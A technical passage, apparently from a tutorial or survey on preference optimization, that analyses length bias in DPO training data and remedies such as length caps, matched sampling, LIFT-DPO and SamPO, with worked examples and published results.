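Unequal weights make the average noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the weighted average is about as noisy as one over 858 equally weighted pairs, which is more than the 700 that matching keeps. A wrong label with a weight of 2.27 also does more than twice the usual harm. If long responses are better on average, wrong labels are most common where a much shorter response won, and those pairs get the largest weights. Capping the weights limits the harm but leaves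 some of the imbalance.

The last column of this table assumes that the person guessing knows both which response is longer and which band the gap falls in.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Share won by longer | Labels guessed from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 65% | 65% |
| Cap at 100 tokens, both directions | 400 | 55% | 55% |
| Cap at 100 tokens, longer-chosen pairs only | 570 | 39% | 68% |
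| Match totals | 700 | 50% | 59% |
| Match within bands | 700 | 50% | 50% |
| Reweight within bands | 1,000 (worth 858) | 50% by weight | 50% |
| Cap both directions, then match | 360 | 50% | 50% |

### Length control in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI used a length cap in a complete training run for Olmo 3 Instruct, a model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. The institute trained it on about 260,000 preference pairs, most of which came from two sources.

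For the delta-learning pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the chosen response and a small one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected response, with no judge involved. The idea is that a reliable difference in quality matters more than the quality of either response. For the GPT-judged pairs, four models, two of them weaker, answered each prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one.

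Both methods favour longer responses, because AI judges tend to prefer them and larger models tend to write them. In each source, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of pairs, so capping the difference at 100 tokens would remove at least those pairs.

The team applied the 100-token cap only to the chat and multi-turn subsets. If "chat" means the prompts from the conversation datasets WildChat and OpenAssistant, these subsets make up about 16% of the final pairs. The mathematics and coding pairs kept their length gaps, which fits the team's observation that longer outputs help on reasoning tasks. The cap on the length difference between chosen and rejected responses could apply to the absolute gap or only to how much longer the chosen response is. As the example shows, these two rules can push length in opposite directions, so anyone copying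 the recipe should check the resulting data.

To choose the cap, the team built datasets with several different caps, trained on each, and picked the best checkpoint for each length budget. They then chose among those checkpoints by plotting performance against length and by reading the answers, which they called "vibe tests".

All of this used length-normalized DPO with β at 5. Olmo 3 reports that preference tuning on length-biased data significantly lengthens answers. If the uncapped runs used the same loss, summing over tokens cannot explain their longer answers, so the result is good evidence that biased labels alone can lengthen answers.

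With the cap, average output length fell substantially. Scores also fell on tests that reward long working, particularly AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems. In the team's informal tests, readers almost always preferred the model with shorter outputs, and the team accepted the lower scores.

The next training stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. Models that started from the length-controlled checkpoint improved more steadily and ended up performing better than those that started from the higher-scoring uncapped one. The team's conjecture for the 7B model is that a concise model could do more within RL's limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. The team applied RL to two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that read better, so the comparison rests on few starting points. The released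 7B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 23.5 to 44.3 during RL, but that gain doesn't measure how much the cap contributed.

### Choosing among several responses to one prompt

When each prompt has several scored responses, a developer can often find a pair of similar length and avoid dropping the prompt. Seven responses form 21 possible pairs. The usual choice, the highest-scoring response against the lowest, tends to produce a large length gap if the judge likes long answers. These scores and lengths are invented:

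| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Tokens | 420 | 300 | 260 | 350 | 310 | 180 | 150 |

The usual rule pairs response 1 with response 7, a gap of +270 tokens. An alternative is to require a minimum score difference, say 0.4, and take the pair with the smallest absolute length gap. This selects responses 2 and 5, which have a gap of −10 tokens and a score difference of 0.5. The contrast in quality is weaker, since the original pair's scores differed by a full point.

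*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses a rule that deliberately favours short responses. In this method, a model writes seven responses to each prompt, scores each one up to 11 times, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. A parameter ρ defines a top tier and a bottom tier of scores:

$$\text{top: } \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big], \qquad \text{bottom: } \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}\big]$$

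S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt. The chosen response is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected response is the longest in the bottom tier. With ρ = 0.4, the top tier in the example runs from 4.4 to 4.8 and the bottom tier from 3.8 to 4.2, so the rule picks response 3 over response 5, with a gap of −50 tokens. With ρ = 0.1, the tiers are narrow and the gap is still +240 tokens. Above ρ = 0.5, the tiers overlap, and the rule could choose a lower-scoring response over a higher-scoring one.

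This rule counteracts the judge's preference for length, but it does not guarantee balance. If ρ is too high, the rule will mostly choose shorter responses. The developer should therefore recount the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs after selection.

The paper tested several settings in the fourth round of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct by self-rewarding, a simpler version of the method that does not train the model to judge. On AlpacaEval, the third-round model had an LC win rate of 34.87%, a raw win rate of 34.59% and an average answer length of 1,967 characters.

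| Selection rule in the fourth round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (scores only) | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Filter out lengths over 2,500 | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

The rule controls length. A single round with ρ = 0 made answers 5% longer, while ρ = 0.3 made them 8% shorter. Its effect on quality is less certain, because moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.3 lowered the raw win rate by about four points but raised the LC win rate by about one. The fixed filter barely changed length and had the lowest LC win rate, possibly because a limit on absolute length removes long answers to questions that need them, whereas the ρ rule compares only answers to the same prompt.

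The best value of ρ also varied. In the full meta-rewarding method, which also trains the model's judging, answers were 2,064 characters long before the fourth round. They grew to 2,127 with ρ = 0.3, and only ρ = 0.4 shortened them, to 2,003. The researchers found the same length bias in the pairs that trained the model's judging, and they dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded a length threshold.

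### Adding length limits to the prompt

The methods so far try to make length irrelevant. LIFT-DPO, introduced in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), makes it depend on the request. The paper argues that many prompts have no single correct length. A request for information about a tennis player could deserve three sentences on a phone or several pages elsewhere. Its method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), puts a word limit in front of the prompt and adjusts the label to match:

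1. Leave out pairs whose responses differ by fewer than 10 words.
2. Copy each remaining pair with a limit 10 words above the longer response. Both responses comply, so the label stays the same.
3. Copy the pair again with a limit drawn at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter response complies, so it becomes the chosen one, whatever the original label was.
4. Train with DPO on the original pairs and both sets of copies.

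The researchers started with 3,200 human-written pairs. After the first step, the longer response was the chosen one in 1,894 pairs and the shorter one in 1,083, so the longer response was chosen 64% of the time, close to the 65% in the example. Copying each pair twice produced 5,954 new pairs. The paper says 1,083 labels were flipped, but under its own rule the flipped labels belong to the 1,894 pairs where the longer response was chosen. The shorter response is therefore chosen in 4,060 of the new pairs, or 68%.

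That does not remove the length bias for ordinary prompts. The training set still includes the original pairs, whose prompts have no length limit, and the longer response wins in 64% of them. One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. When a user asks for help with handwriting, the trained model writes 12 words under a 20-word limit, 31 under a 40-word limit, 70 under an 80-word limit and 456 without a limit.

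LIFT-DPO suits applications whose prompts can specify the desired answer length. In 2024, many strong models followed length limits poorly. On a version of AlpacaEval with added word limits, one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of cases. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, LIFT training greatly reduced violations and improved win rates without harming performance on standard tasks. A developer who wants shorter answers by default should combine LIFT with a balancing rule for the preference pairs that have no length limit.

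### Relabelling with a length-corrected reward

Relabelling keeps every pair and changes some of the labels. The developer scores both responses with a reward model, subtracts the estimated effect of length, and chooses the response with the higher corrected score. Suppose a 300-token response scores 5.2, a 200-token response scores 5.0, and the estimated bias is 0.003 points per token. The corrected scores are 4.3 and 4.4, so the shorter response becomes the chosen one. In the example dataset, a net change of 150 labels from longer to shorter would give 500 pairs with the longer response chosen and 500 with the shorter one chosen.

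Estimating the bias is the difficult step. A simple regression of reward on length counts the whole correlation as bias, including any part that exists because longer responses are better, so the correction would penalize useful detail. Some researchers instead design the reward model to separate length from quality during training. In either case, the developer should read a sample of the changed labels, because changing a label by mistake trains the model on the opposite of the original preference, which is worse than losing a pair to a mistaken deletion.

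### Length gaps that come from the response writers

Length bias can arise before anyone judges the responses, if one model writes most of the chosen responses and another writes most of the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the extreme case, in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. For any yes-or-no feature of the text, such as the use of bullet points, they derive how well that feature alone predicts the label:

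$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

Here p_c is the share of responses with the feature from the model that writes the chosen responses, and p_r is the same share for the model that writes the rejected ones. If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

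The team generated new responses for an existing set of prompts and measured how often the chosen one was longer.

| Writer of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen longer | Median gap, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, several models and an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

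The Qwen row uses the same two models as Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, which helps explain why those pairs needed a cap. The OLMo 2 rows show that a larger model does not always write more.

They also show that balancing length is not enough. Even an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias gave poor results. On mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could often tell chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC (the probability of ranking a random chosen response above a random rejected one, 50% by chance) was 83% for one pair of writers and 100% for another. A model can still learn such cues when length no longer predicts the label.

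Curci and colleagues found that training OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. They did not remove the formatting cues to see whether performance recovered, so the evidence that the cues caused the failure is indirect. Using nine writer models instead of two, without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

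*Olmo 3* found the opposite. Its delta-learning pairs alone gave a 7B model an average score of 57.6, compared with 55.5 for an older dataset of responses from several models. Adding GPT-judged pairs to the delta-learning pairs raised the average to 60.4. The two studies trained different models on different prompts, so it remains unclear when responses from two models are enough.

Using responses from more models does not necessarily balance length either. Curci and colleagues note that if stronger models tend to write longer answers, mixing models preserves that correlation. They also show that biases can cancel across a dataset while remaining strong in each domain. If the longer response wins 70% of 500 coding pairs and 30% of 500 chat pairs, the overall share is 50%, but someone who sees the prompts can guess 70% of the labels by picking the longer response for coding and the shorter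 one for chat. Matching should therefore use separate bands for each domain.

### What balancing costs

The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it discards data. *LIONs* (2024), a study of methods for aligning language models, found that training on a random set ten times larger than its filtered sets worked better. Because the sets differed in size as well as selection, this does not show that random pairs are better at equal numbers. It does suggest that strict filters are not worthwhile when they remove most of a dataset.

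However, adding more pairs can lower performance. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs. AIME scores were still rising when the other two began to fall. A developer with several hundred thousand pairs could therefore discard many of them without losing much conversational performance. Reweighting is a better choice for a developer with only 5,000 pairs.

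Balancing also removes useful detail. In the example, matching drops 140 of the 195 pairs in which the winning response was more than 300 tokens longer. Some of those responses surely won because they contained a derivation or a warning that the other lacked. A rule based only on token counts cannot distinguish such detail from padding. Losing these pairs may partly explain the fall in Olmo 3's mathematics scores, although the shorter answers could also have lowered the scores directly. Leaving reasoning tasks uncapped, as the Olmo team did, limits the problem. The developer can also read some of the discarded pairs in each domain and raise the cap where the extra length was useful.

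Third, other selection rules can undo the balancing. Many pipelines keep the pairs with the largest difference in reward, and if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, this tends to select pairs in which the chosen response is much longer. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, selecting pairs with an external reward model gave an LC win rate of 24.63% after one round, compared with 27.85% when the model judged its own responses. The paper suggests that the external model's length bias may explain the gap.

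Yet DPO benefits from a large difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. The Olmo team raised its average score from 56.3 to 57.4 by always using the worst answer as the rejected one. Developers should choose pairs for quality first, then apply the length rule, and then recount the pairs in the final data whose chosen answer is longer. They should also watch for length bias when choosing among trained models. Scores on MATH and AIME rise with answer length, so the Olmo team gave more weight to other benchmarks when candidates tied after RL.

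The benefits of balancing do not always outweigh these drawbacks. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 2023 study of RLHF by Singhal and colleagues found that neither balancing preferences nor truncating responses always helped.

### Why balanced labels do not balance the token sum

Matching changes how often long responses are preferred, but plain DPO still sums over tokens within each pair. For example, pairs A and B from the introduction to DPO would form a perfectly balanced two-pair dataset, yet their margins differ.

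With the same log-ratios (0.05 per chosen token and 0.02 per rejected token), the difference in margins grows from 0.7 at a length gap of 100 tokens to about 3.8 at 538 tokens, a gap that was common in Olmo 3's unfiltered data.

For example, two preference pairs might each contain a 100-token response and a 638-token response. The longer response is preferred in one pair and the shorter response in the other.

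| | Margin Δ | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 638-token response chosen | 2.99 | 0.05 |
| 100-token response chosen | −0.78 | 0.69 |

The labels are balanced, but the second pair has about 14 times the weight of the first. With negative log-ratios, the pair with the long chosen response could dominate instead. The weights are equal only at the first training step, so matching works as the developer expects at the start but may not later.

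A two-sided cap limits this effect, because with a gap of 100 tokens the two weights are only 0.31 and 0.48. Matching and reweighting alone leave the large gaps in place, so a developer who uses plain DPO has a reason to cap the gap as well as match the labels, even though this leaves only 360 pairs in the example. Length-normalized DPO avoids the problem. With plain DPO's summed loss, only pairs of equal length avoid it completely, unless the developer also changes which tokens the loss counts.

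## Down-sampling tokens with SamPO

SamPO keeps the preference pairs and the DPO loss but counts the same number of tokens from both responses. Lu and colleagues designed it to address answers that get longer without getting better. In an example from their conference poster, a Baichuan2-13B model has to find the missing term of a proportion. The starting model gave a wrong answer with a length of 464. After 500 steps of plain DPO, the answer was correct and had a length of 574. After 1,000 steps, it was still correct but had a length of 2,341.

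### The algorithm

For each pair, the trainer runs both complete responses through both models, as in plain DPO. It then takes the shared length T_m, draws that many token positions at random from each response, and sums the log-ratios at those positions only.

```
for each pair (x, y_c, y_r):
    # one log-ratio per token, from the full responses
    l_c = token_logps(policy, x, y_c) - token_logps(reference, x, y_c)
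    l_r = token_logps(policy, x, y_r) - token_logps(reference, x, y_r)

    T_m = min(len(l_c), len(l_r))
    S_c = draw(T_m, from = positions of l_c)   # uniform, no repeats
    S_r = draw(T_m, from = positions of l_r)

    margin = beta * (sum(l_c[S_c]) - sum(l_r[S_r]))
    loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))
```

The shorter response has exactly T_m tokens, so SamPO keeps all of them and samples only from the longer response. If the responses have 200 and 100 tokens, the loss counts 100 tokens from each. SamPO does not truncate the text, so if token 180 is sampled, its probability still depends on the 179 tokens before it.

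Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, describe SamPO as random token weighting. Plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1, while SamPO gives each token of the longer response a weight of 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5 in the 200-token response. Li and colleagues object that random sampling cannot distinguish the tokens that answer the question from the rest.

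Lu and colleagues' formula does not specify whether a draw can include the same token twice. *Style-Debiased DPO* uses its own implementation because Hugging Face's training library had none. This implementation samples tokens without replacement, uses the same positions for the trained model and the reference model, and draws new positions at every step. In a check with sampling switched off, the code reproduced the library's log-probabilities exactly.

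The code must use the same token positions for both models. Otherwise, it would subtract the reference model's log-probability for one token from the trained model's log-probability for another. A developer can catch this error at the first training step, when the two models are identical and every margin should be zero.

### The expected margin

Every token in a response of T tokens has the same chance, T_m/T, of entering the draw S. The expected sum is therefore the shared length times the mean log-ratio:

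$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{T_m}{T}\,\ell_t = T_m\,\bar\ell$$

Applying this to both responses gives the expected margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\,T_m\,(\bar\ell_c - \bar\ell_r)$$

In the running example, β is 0.1 and the mean log-ratios are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. SamPO's expected margin is 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1, whichever response is longer. Plain DPO gave 0.3 when the chosen response was longer and 0 when it was shorter. If the log-ratios are instead −0.01 and −0.02, SamPO's expected margin is still 0.1, while plain DPO gives 0 when the chosen response is longer and 0.3 when it is shorter.

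SamPO also removes the imbalance that remained after matching pairs by length. Plain DPO gave a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 638-token rejected one about 14 times the weight of the pair with those lengths swapped. With the same log-ratios, SamPO's expected margin is 0.3 for both pairs, so each gets a weight of 0.43.

The margin of length-normalized DPO is β times the difference between the two mean log-ratios. At the same β, SamPO's expected margin is therefore T_m times that of length-normalized DPO. With a shared length T_m of 50 tokens, SamPO at β = 0.1 has the same expected margin as length-normalized DPO at β = 5, the value used for Olmo 3 and Limite 1B.

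Because of the factor T_m, SamPO removes the effect of the length gap but not every effect of length. At the same per-token advantage of 0.01, a pair with a shared length of 1,000 tokens has an expected margin of 1.0, ten times that of the running example. If a 10-token refusal is paired with a 400-token answer, SamPO counts only 2.5% of the answer's tokens at each step.

SamPO does not correct biased labels either. In the earlier count of token gradients, where the longer response won 56% of the time, plain DPO gave the 200-token responses a net upward push of 1,200 at the first training step. SamPO counts only 100 tokens from each response, which halves the push to 600. This removes the extra influence of long responses in the loss, but longer responses are still labelled as preferred more often.

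### How much noise the sampling adds

Log-ratios vary from token to token, so the sampled sum depends on the draw. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t\Big] = T_m\Big(1 - \frac{T_m}{T}\Big)s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_t - \bar\ell)^2$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the token log-ratios within the response. The factor in brackets accounts for drawing tokens without replacement. It is zero for the shorter response, because every token is drawn, and approaches 1 for the longer response when that response is much longer than the shorter one.

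Suppose s is 0.2 in the 200-token response, a value invented for illustration. The sampled sum then has a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 2. Multiplying by β² gives the margin a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the expected margin of 0.1. If the draws are roughly normal, about one in four gives a negative margin. Drawing with repeats would make the shorter response noisy too and double the standard deviation to 0.28.

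The noise is large for a single pair, but an update averages over many pairs. In a batch of 128 similar pairs, the standard deviation of the average margin is about 0.01. Longer responses also reduce the relative noise, because the expected margin grows in proportion to T_m, while the noise grows only with the square root of T_m.

Some effect of the noise survives averaging. The function −log σ(Δ) is convex, meaning that it curves upward, so an unlucky draw raises the loss by more than an equally lucky one lowers it. If the margin is −0.04 in half the draws and 0.24 in the other half, the average loss is 0.6468. A constant margin of 0.1 would give 0.6444. For small noise, the extra loss is approximately

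$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\operatorname{Var}[\Delta]$$

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) derives the general form of this expression for dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training. The noise acts as a penalty on variance. In SamPO, the model can reduce this penalty by making the log-ratios within the longer response more even, so that the draws differ little from one another. The penalty is strongest when the margin is near zero and fades once the model ranks the pair confidently.

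*On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) objects that the approximation relies on a divergent series. But for this loss, the series converges whenever the noise shifts the margin by less than π, which is more than 20 standard deviations in the example.

The penalty in the example is 0.0025, about 0.4% of the loss. If s were 1 instead of 0.2, the penalty would be 25 times as large and add about 10% to the loss. A developer can find out which case applies by logging the standard deviation of the token log-ratios in the longer responses.

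The formulas also allow a noise-free version, which multiplies each response's mean log-ratio by T_m. It has the same expected margin and needs only each response's total log-ratio and length, so stored totals from the reference model would be enough. Lu and colleagues tested a similar version with a different multiplier. A developer who trains with random draws can still use the noise-free margin to track held-out pairs.

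### Results on AlpacaEval

Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for three passes, with β set to 0.1 for both plain DPO and SamPO. The last column shows the average score on GSM8K, IFEval, PiQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Tokens per answer | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B before training | 9.99% | 5.09% | 262 | 49.69 |
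| Plain DPO | 15.02% | 10.66% | 372 | 52.80 |
| SamPO | 17.60% | 11.77% | 339 | 52.99 |
| Llama-3-8B before training | 22.92% | 22.57% | 421 | 61.09 |
| Plain DPO | 23.20% | 23.34% | 422 | 62.76 |
| SamPO | 32.01% | 28.97% | 375 | 64.18 |

On Tulu2, plain DPO added 110 tokens to the average answer and SamPO added 77. SamPO prevented 30% of the growth, but its answers were still 29% longer than the starting model's. Its raw win rate was higher than plain DPO's even though its answers were shorter, which is more convincing than a higher LC win rate alone. The benchmark averages were almost equal because SamPO scored 1.9 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points higher on TruthfulQA.

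SamPO's gain on Llama is larger but harder to interpret as evidence that it reduces verbosity, because plain DPO had not lengthened the answers. Plain DPO is also a weak baseline here, since it barely improved the win rate. SimPO, whose loss uses no reference model, reached an LC win rate of 31.29% in the same comparison. Most of SamPO's lead in the benchmark average came from IFEval, where it scored 57.03 and plain DPO scored 51.80.

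Shorter answers cannot explain all of SamPO's gain on Llama. After one pass at β = 0.1, the model's answers averaged 420 tokens, one fewer than before training, but its LC win rate had already risen from 22.92% to 29.06%.

Lu and colleagues' headline claim is that SamPO improves on DPO by up to 12%. That figure matches the gap between plain DPO, which scored 23.20%, and Iterative SamPO, which scored 35.14% but also updates the reference model during training. DPO with the same updates scored 25.50%, so the like-for-like gain is 9.6 points. The poster's bar chart also labels both SamPO and Iterative SamPO scores as "SamPO".

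The published sample answers add little evidence of quality. Lu and colleagues present one about the Japanese battleship Yamato as a success for SamPO. The plain DPO model produced a clearly worse answer, that no battleship was specifically called Yamato. But the SamPO answer, which they call correct, dates the ship's launch to December 1941 and its commissioning to a year later. The ship was actually launched in August 1940 and commissioned in December 1941.

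### Dialogues, summaries and human ratings

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on the two human-labelled datasets that Park and colleagues used. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 256 prompts with those of the starting model, which had already learned to imitate the chosen responses.

| | Dialogues, win rate | Dialogues, tokens | TL;DR, win rate | TL;DR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
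| Plain DPO | 74.5% | 250.1 | 61.0% | 53.8 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113.0 | 65.7% | 69.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.5% | 254.0 | 73.6% | 66.7 |
| Iterative SamPO | 79.1% | 137.6 | 73.6% | 49.5 |

On the dialogues, SamPO more than halved the length of the answers. Plain DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens and the team had set a limit of 256, so most of them must have reached the limit or come close. Without it, they would probably have been longer. The limit may also have made plain DPO lose some comparisons, because GPT-4 would have judged answers that stopped mid-sentence.

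On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were 29% longer than plain DPO's. This may be because the log-ratios were mostly positive, in which case plain DPO's weights would have discouraged length and SamPO would have removed that effect. Lu and colleagues do not report the log-ratios, so this is a guess. With an updated reference model, however, SamPO's summaries were the shorter ones.

The TL;DR win rates differ by only 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4 points for 256 prompts. But Li and colleagues found some independent support for the difference when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same dataset. SamPO had the highest win rate of the existing methods they compared, including plain DPO.

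For the largest test, Lu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen1.5-72B for one pass over about 480,000 preference pairs. Thirty annotators then marked answers to 500 to 1,000 difficult cases in each category as acceptable or incorrect.

| Acceptable answers | Before training | Plain DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.25% | 85.33% | 87.50% |
| Logical reasoning | 69.52% | 73.25% | 83.57% |
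| Role-play | 59.12% | 57.41% | 63.61% |

The 10-point gap on logical reasoning is far too large to come from the choice of cases, but the 2-point gap on reading comprehension could easily be chance. This is the best evidence that SamPO improves answers as judged by people, not just by AI. It doesn't show how SamPO affects verbosity, because Lu and colleagues give no output lengths for these models. They also trained only one model with each method.

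### Tests by other researchers

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy for DPO's side effects and includes SamPO among its baselines. The researchers trained two base models on UltraFeedback after ordinary instruction tuning.

On AlpacaEval, SamPO made Mistral-7B's answers 14% shorter than plain DPO's and raised the LC win rate from 9.7% to 11.2%. With Llama2-13B, the answers were 5% shorter and the LC win rate fell from 8.0% to 7.4%. Both changes in the win rate are small enough to be due to chance. Plain DPO made answers longer than those of the instruction-tuned models, and SamPO prevented 34% of that growth for Mistral-7B and 25% for Llama2-13B, which is close to the 30% in Lu and colleagues' Tulu2 run.

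The reduction varied more on other prompts. On MT-Bench, SamPO shortened Mistral's answers by 19% and left Llama2's almost unchanged. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it shortened Mistral's answers by 2% and Llama2's by 5%.

SamPO does not always shorten answers. Its TL;DR summaries showed this, and Ferrara and colleagues found that its answers on MultiPref were longer than plain DPO's. On data like UltraFeedback, a developer can reasonably hope SamPO will prevent about a quarter to a third of the growth in length, but should measure the effect.

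### Averaging and top-k sampling

If SamPO is, on average, length normalization with added noise, the random draw may be unnecessary. Lu and colleagues tested this on Tulu2 with a version that averages the token log-ratios in each response and multiplies both averages by the pair's mean length, (T_c + T_r)/2. They argue that averaging loses the variation among tokens.

Their other alternative, top-k sampling, takes the T_m tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of random ones.

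| Tulu2-13B | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Tokens per answer | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (SamPO) | 17.60% | 11.77% | 339 | 52.99 |
| Averaging | 14.53% | 9.21% | 283 | 52.40 |
| Top-k | 14.34% | 10.65% | 341 | 52.25 |

SamPO's random draw had the best scores, but averaging controlled length much better, adding only 21 tokens to the starting model's answers compared with SamPO's 77. Based on this table, a developer who mainly wants shorter answers might choose averaging.

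The averaging version also changes the size of the margin, as well as removing the random sampling. In the running example, the mean length is 150 tokens and the shared length is 100, so averaging gives a margin of 0.15, while SamPO's expected margin is 0.1. For responses of 638 and 100 tokens, the averaging version's margin is 3.7 times SamPO's. Multiplying the margin is like raising β for that pair, and a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. This could explain both the shorter answers and the lower win rates, even if the sampling noise has no benefit. Multiplying the averages by the shared length, T_m, would have made a cleaner test.

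Top-k sampling reintroduces a length bias because a longer response has more tokens to choose from. Suppose again that s is 0.2 in the 200-token response and that its log-ratios are normally distributed. The largest 100 then average about 0.16 above the mean of all 200. The margin is 1.7 when the long response is chosen and −1.5 when it is rejected, a much larger difference than in plain DPO, where the margins are 0.3 and 0.

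Despite this, the top-k model's answers were almost exactly as long as SamPO's. The gradient weight may be one reason. At those margins, it is 0.15 for the pair with the long chosen response and 0.82 for the pair with the long rejected one, so the overestimated pairs have little influence on training.

### Random seeds and β

SamPO samples tokens at random, so its results could vary from run to run. Lu and colleagues repeated the Llama training with three random seeds, using Iterative SamPO. The LC win rates were 35.14%, 34.41% and 34.01%, and the average answer lengths were 377, 372 and 378 tokens, so the sampling noise evidently averages out over a full training run. They did not repeat the training for plain SamPO or for the Tulu2 ablations, where the differences of about 3 points come from single runs.

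They also varied β for plain SamPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one pass through the data.

| β | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Tokens per answer | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.12% | 24.81% | 317 | 41.37 |
| 0.05 | 29.99% | 27.55% | 396 | 39.05 |
| 0.1 | 29.06% | 27.88% | 420 | 39.17 |
| 0.3 | 28.46% | 28.22% | 422 | 37.70 |
| 0.5 | 26.71% | 26.71% | 424 | 37.58 |

The starting model's answers averaged 421 tokens. Their length hardly changed at high β, but at lower β, where the model was freer to change, they became shorter. With plain DPO, Park and colleagues found that answers grew longer as β fell. They used other models and datasets, so SamPO may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a developer who switches from plain DPO to SamPO can't assume that raising β will shorten the answers.

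The best β depends on which win rate is used. At β = 0.01, the answers are a quarter shorter than at 0.1 and the LC win rate is 4 points higher, but the raw win rate is 3 points lower. The LC correction can give short answers too much credit, so the setting with the highest LC win rate is not clearly the best. Most of the change in length occurs between 0.01 and 0.05, which makes that the natural range for a finer search.

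### When almost every rejected response is longer

*Style-Debiased DPO* tested SamPO in September 2026 on data with an extreme length bias in the opposite direction. The researchers wanted a model to answer, from memory, questions about the stories in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about the stories, then on 52,582 preference pairs. The chosen responses came from a fixed template, and the rejected ones were the model's own answers.

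The rejected response was longer in 98.1% of the multiple-choice pairs, averaging 135 words against 61 for the chosen response, and in 99.5% of the free-text pairs, averaging 254 words against 73. About two thirds of the rejected responses were also factually correct. These pairs resemble the UltraFeedback subset in which every chosen response was the shorter one, where plain DPO collapsed but SamPO did not.

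| After all the preference data | Accuracy | Mean words | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.21% | 28 | 11 |
| Plain DPO | 54.64% | 15 | 5 |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 2 | 2 |

SamPO finished 2.7 points ahead of plain DPO and was more stable. Its accuracy stayed between 56.5% and 57.3% at all four checkpoints, while plain DPO peaked at 56.01% and then declined. The researchers conclude that the difference in length caused part of plain DPO's failure, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' experiment. However, SamPO improved on the model before preference training by only 1.1 points, and it was run only once. Three runs of the paper's own method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points at their best checkpoints.

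The drawback was that SamPO's outputs shrank to just "Answer: X.", where X is an option's letter. That is enough for a multiple-choice test but would be useless in most conversations.

The researchers offer an explanation, which they say is untested. SamPO no longer pushes down the long rejected response in proportion to its length, so mainly the gradient towards the chosen response remains. Giving reasons then brings no benefit, and the model settles on the shortest response that fits the required format.

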